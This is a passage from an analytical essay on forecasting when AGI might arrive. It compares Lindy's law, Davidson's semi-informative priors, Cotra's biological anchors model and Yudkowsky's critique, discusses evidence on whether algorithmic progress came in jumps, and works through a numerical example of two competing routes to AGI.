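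How well Lindy's law fits the past depends on which advances are counted. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, as the transformer is now, so under the law there was an even chance of another such advance by 1985. The next entry on Alexander's list came in 2010, and the law implied only a 21% chance of a wait that long (9 ÷ 43). But his list leaves out backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change, which became widely known in 1986. If that counts, the wait was ten years, close to the nine years at which the law put the chance at even.

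A sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted AI forecasters to compare themselves with the many people who wrongly predicted that a technology would arrive by a certain year, and to explain why they wouldn't make the same mistakes. Lindy's law can't provide that explanation, because its only input is the time since the last success.

An advance as big as the transformer might not supply what AI still needs to reach AGI. It could, for example, make video models a hundred times cheaper without solving lasting memory. If one such advance in three supplied what is missing, the 53% chance that the next one comes within ten years would become about an 18% chance that it comes in that time and is the right one. Alexander predicts that companies would try every available idea if LLMs stalled. That partly answers the problem, since they would then be looking for the missing ability in particular,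 but it doesn't help much if none of those ideas works.

Another objection is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects usually offset each other, so the time between advances stays about constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do research too, so he thinks Lindy's law is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the wait.

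If advances came at a constant average rate, however, Lindy's law would be the wrong formula, because a long wait would not be a reason to expect a longer one. The six entries on his list cover about 67 years, counting from 1957, so the average gap is 13.4 years. At that rate, the chance of another entry within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/13.4), or 53%, the same as Lindy's law gives for the transformer. The match is a coincidence, since the list includes advances smaller than the transformer, but it suggests that the ten-year figure doesn't depend on using Lindy's law. The two formulas differ more over longer periods, with the constant rate giving 87% within 27 years and Lindy's law giving 75%.

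Alexander also argues that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while more computing power still improves LLMs. This is somewhat at odds with his use of Lindy's law, because if companies have mostly been scaling since 2017, they haven't spent those nine years seriously searching for a new method. They could find the next breakthrough quickly once they start looking, but they may not start for years.

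#### Time to mature

A new method also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. If somebody found a new method in 2030, he argues, any large laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain.

Building up computing power took time, and so did learning how best to scale transformers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this learning took researchers many years, and that another architecture might take similar effort. Kaplan's scaling law came out three years after the transformer, and the Chinchilla team corrected it two years after that. With more chips and AI systems to run the experiments, researchers would probably be faster next time,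 but Alexander gives no evidence that they could skip this stage.

### Treating each year as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much AI research people have done and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that someone will build AGI in the next few years.

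Davidson starts from Laplace's rule for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. If each year of AGI research counts as a trial that could succeed or fail, the rule gives a 20% chance of success between 2021 and 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

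He therefore adds an estimate of how hard AGI looked at the start. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). This is the version of his formula that he uses for his central estimate. The chance of failing next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance of failing again the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, which leaves:

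P(success within k years) = k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for N is 300. By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failed years, so the chance of AGI in the next ten is 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 10 ÷ 379, which is 2.6%. His preferred range for N is 100 to 1,000, which puts the chance between 5.6% and 0.9%.

Davidson arrived at 300 by looking at several kinds of achievement that AGI resembles. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of that group, N would be 76 and the chance for the next ten years would be 6.5%. But all 11 efforts succeeded, so his list has the same hindsight problem as Alexander's. He also considered inventions that transformed work and society, which are much rarer. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor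 of three or more.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's formula gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each year is one trial. The figure rises to 8% if trials depend on the amount of work researchers do, and to 15% if they depend on computing power, because both grow fast and so each year contains more trials. In 2021, he combined these versions into an overall estimate of 8%.

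A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a post that explains the method, calls it useless because AGI research had no clear "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of criticism by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to describe how long a project might take. Someone who dislikes them can instead choose the chance of success over the first 20 years and get nearly the same results.

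A more serious weakness is that Davidson's imaginary hermit knows nothing about how AI has progressed. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his short-term figures too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. After five more years of rapid progress, including the release of ChatGPT, it probably makes them too low.

#### Why the answers are so far apart

Davidson's 2.6% and the 53% from Lindy's law are closely related mathematically. If N is 1, his formula becomes k ÷ (n + k), which is Lindy's law. That would mean that researchers had expected success in the very first year, so that only the record of failure gives any reason to expect a long wait. Changing one input at a time shows what produces the gap:

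| | 9 years since the last success | 70 years without success |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 (Lindy's law) | 53% | 12.5% |
| N = 300 (Davidson's central value) | 3.1% | 2.6% |

If a forecaster keeps Lindy's law but applies it to the 70-year search for AGI, the chance of success in the next ten years falls from 53% to 12.5%. If she keeps the nine years but expects the task to be as hard as Davidson does, the chance falls to 3.1%. So the initial estimate of difficulty affects the forecast more than the number of years does.

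Neither figure is the chance that somebody will find the missing method in the next ten years. Alexander's figure counts any transformer-sized advance, including many that would leave AGI unsolved. Davidson's covers AGI by any method, and his formula ignores everything researchers have learned since 1956, including what remains to be solved. A reasonable estimate for the missing method probably lies between the two, but that is a very wide range. Forecasters can't narrow it by checking who has been right before because, as Sarma and colleagues note, no AGI forecasts have been resolved.

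### Forecasts from computing power

Another group of forecasts mostly avoids the question of discovery by asking when known methods would have enough computing power. The best-known example is the biological anchors model, which Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, developed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. The model works roughly like this:

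1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the architectures of 2020. Nobody knows, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain and all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution.
2. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Estimate how much computation companies will be able to afford each year, from the price of chips and their willingness to spend.
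4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

This model accounts for unknown algorithms mainly through the halving in step 2. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would make an impossible training run feasible. She also left a 10% chance that all her anchors were far too low. But she assigned no separate date or probability to a new method. In her model, inventing one would make the required computation fall faster.

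#### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that nobody can forecast an undiscovered method. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know very little about the other two, and an error in any of the three is enough to ruin the forecast.

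His main example is Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans by about 2010. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and when supercomputers would reach it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, two years early, but nobody knew how to use that power to create human-level AI.

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's model makes a similar mistake in the other direction. He argues that companies won't have to keep using the methods of 2020, and that by the 2050s somebody will have found one that needs less computing power. If AGI arrives in 2040, he writes, it will be by "some route that you don't know how to take". Because knowledge accumulates, an estimate based on today's methods will tend to put AGI too late.

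Yudkowsky also proposes checking the model against the past. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years, a network designed before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice GPT-2's computation. A program using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016. He finds both implausible.

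Cotra's defenders answered that the model sets a limit on how late AGI will arrive. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the model but argues that it is still useful. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disputes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the model assumes AGI will come from modern machine learning. If 2020's methods would be enough by 2052, a better method could only make AGI arrive sooner. This defence works only if 2020's methods would be enough at some scale, so someone who agrees with Byrnes that LLMs lack the core of intelligence has no reason to accept 2052 as a limit.

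#### How the model did

By 2026 the forecast looked too late, mostly because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model's inputs with later measurements. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but algorithms improved about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she had assumed. She had based her estimate on a study of image classifiers and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main input.

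A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as the best models of 2020 had, which is about the distance that Astral Codex Ten gives:

| Growth in effective compute | Years to grow 10¹²-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year, as the model assumed | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 8.3 times a year, with only the algorithms corrected | 13.1 | 2033 |
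| 10.7 times a year, as measured | 11.7 | 2032 |

These dates are close to the results of the full calculations. A 2023 update of Cotra's model, which accounted for AI speeding up its own research, had a median of 2043. With the measured growth rates, that median moves to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten finds Yudkowsky partly right. The paradigm change he expected hasn't happened, and the development of reasoning models in 2024 was too small to count as one. But he had argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning would succeed early or because somebody would replace it, and that now looks right. This is a fair summary, but AGI hasn't arrived yet. If current methods stall just short of AGI, his warning about unknown routes could still matter most.

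#### Newer models

Several newer forecasts start from METR's time horizons instead of biology. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has guessed that AI will start to seriously improve itself when it can do tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach three working weeks (120 hours) around March 2027 and three months (about 500 hours) around November 2027.

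This rough calculation can represent a new method only as a change in the doubling time. It also assumes that no missing ability will stop the trend before it reaches a few months. In a related criticism, Gundlach and colleagues think several AI forecasts, including one from 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, wrongly assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency.

### Did algorithms improve steadily or in jumps?

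Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation a model needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000. They wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

They first trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, such as the way the network marks each word's position. Most changes saved less than half of the computation. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, gave a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

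They then compared transformers with LSTMs at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at the weakest level of performance they compared and 29-fold at a stronger one. Extrapolated to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017, it was about 77-fold. For 2023, they estimated how much each change had contributed:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total gain |
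|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so two tenfold gains would each account for half of a hundredfold gain. By this estimate, two changes produced 88% of the progress that the researchers could account for. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues, who credit most past gains to many small improvements.

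The evidence isn't conclusive. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also put far more effort into finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and some of the difference may come from better training data and other improvements that the team didn't test. The study also stops in 2023, before the growth of reinforcement learning.

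Even so, it supports Yudkowsky's point about GPT-2. If switching to the transformer in 2017 was equivalent to using about 77 times as much computation, a pre-transformer network would have needed far more than twice GPT-2's computation to match it. At the study's average rate of about 2.1-fold a year, a 77-fold gain would take nearly six years, yet it came from a single invention. Someone who fits a smooth line to several decades of progress may therefore get the average rate right and still be years off on any particular date.

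The study also helps explain Cotra's error. If algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales, an estimate from small image classifiers will be too low for the biggest language models. Growth in computing power may also account for much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress, because it increases the gains from the same invention every year. In that case, algorithmic progress would slow when spending did, unless somebody made another large discovery.

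Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. This is plausible, but they measured how much compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance at predicting text. Their results show that the last new architecture mattered a great deal, but they don't show that AGI needs another one.

They also warn that such an invention may look unimpressive until somebody tries it at scale. So the missing method may already be in a published paper that nobody has taken seriously.

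### A worked example with two routes

Yudkowsky's either-or reasoning suggests treating the current approach and a new one as competitors in a race. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

- There is a 50% chance that the current approach is enough for AGI. If it is, AGI is equally likely to arrive that way at any time in the next ten years.
- The wait for a new approach follows Lindy's law for a nine-year-old idea, and the approach then needs three years to mature.
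- A new approach is always enough for AGI, and its timing doesn't depend on whether the current approach works.

The chance that a new approach is ready within t years is the chance of discovering it within t − 3 years, or (t − 3) ÷ (t + 6). For ten years, that is 7 ÷ 16, or 43.75%. The chance that it produces the first AGI within ten years can then be worked out as follows:

1. If the current approach isn't enough, the new one only has to be ready in time. This adds 0.5 × 43.75% = 21.9%.
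2. If the current approach is enough, the new one also has to arrive before it. Averaging over every possible arrival date for the current approach gives a chance of (7 − 9 ln(16/9)) ÷ 10, or 18.2%. This adds 0.5 × 18.2% = 9.1%.
3. Together, these come to 31.0%.
4. The chance that neither approach produces AGI within ten years is 0.5 × 9/16 = 28.1%, so the chance that at least one does is 71.9%.
5. If AGI arrives within ten years, the chance that a new approach got there first is therefore 31.0 ÷ 71.9, or 43%.

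The same method gives the other columns:

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by either route | 39% | 72% | 100% |
| A new approach produces it first | 15% | 31% | 59% |
| New approach's share of the cases in which AGI arrives | 38% | 43% | 59% |

A forecaster with these beliefs could say both that the first AGI will probably come from a new approach and that, if it arrives within ten years, it will probably come from the current one. This is because a new approach needs at least three years to mature. If five years went by without AGI, she should lower the chance that the current approach is enough from 50% to 33%, because half of the dates on which it could have succeeded would have passed.

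For comparison, one participant in an online discussion of new paradigms said that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have more or less scaled to it. The corresponding figure in this example, if AGI arrives within ten years, is 57%.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. The figures are the new approach's share of the cases in which AGI arrives:

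| Assumption changed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 43% | 59% |
| The current approach is enough with probability 80% | 24% | 26% | 35% |
| A new approach needs no time to mature | 62% | 56% | 66% |
| The required advance is as big as deep learning (age 16) | 27% | 32% | 56% |
| There is only a 50% chance that the new approach is enough, and no other follows | 23% | 25% | 39% |
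| The wait follows Davidson's formula instead of Lindy's law | 2% | 2% | 50% |

Removing the time a new approach needs to mature raises its share for the next five years from 38% to 62%, so short-term forecasts depend heavily on Alexander's claim that companies could scale up a new method quickly. The change to Davidson's formula has the largest effect, cutting the ten-year share from 43% to 2%. He designed the formula for AGI as a whole, not for a single route, so the 2% isn't his estimate. But the drop shows that the ten-year forecast depends heavily on how hard the forecaster thinks the discovery is.

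The example also assumes that the two routes are independent. The new method's share goes up if better language models speed up the search for it, and goes down, at least for the next ten years, if the problem that stops language models is also very hard for people to solve.

A new approach in this example could be one that somebody has already proposed, such as JEPA, or one that nobody has formulated. If half of the new approaches that succeed are already on paper in 2026, the share that belongs to an unknown method falls by half:

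| First AGI comes from | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current approach | 62% | 57% | 41% |
| A new approach already on paper | 19% | 22% | 30% |
| A method nobody had formulated in 2026 | 19% | 22% | 30% |

Over the next five years, published ideas should probably account for more than half of the successes, because researchers can start testing them today but would have to discover an unknown method first.
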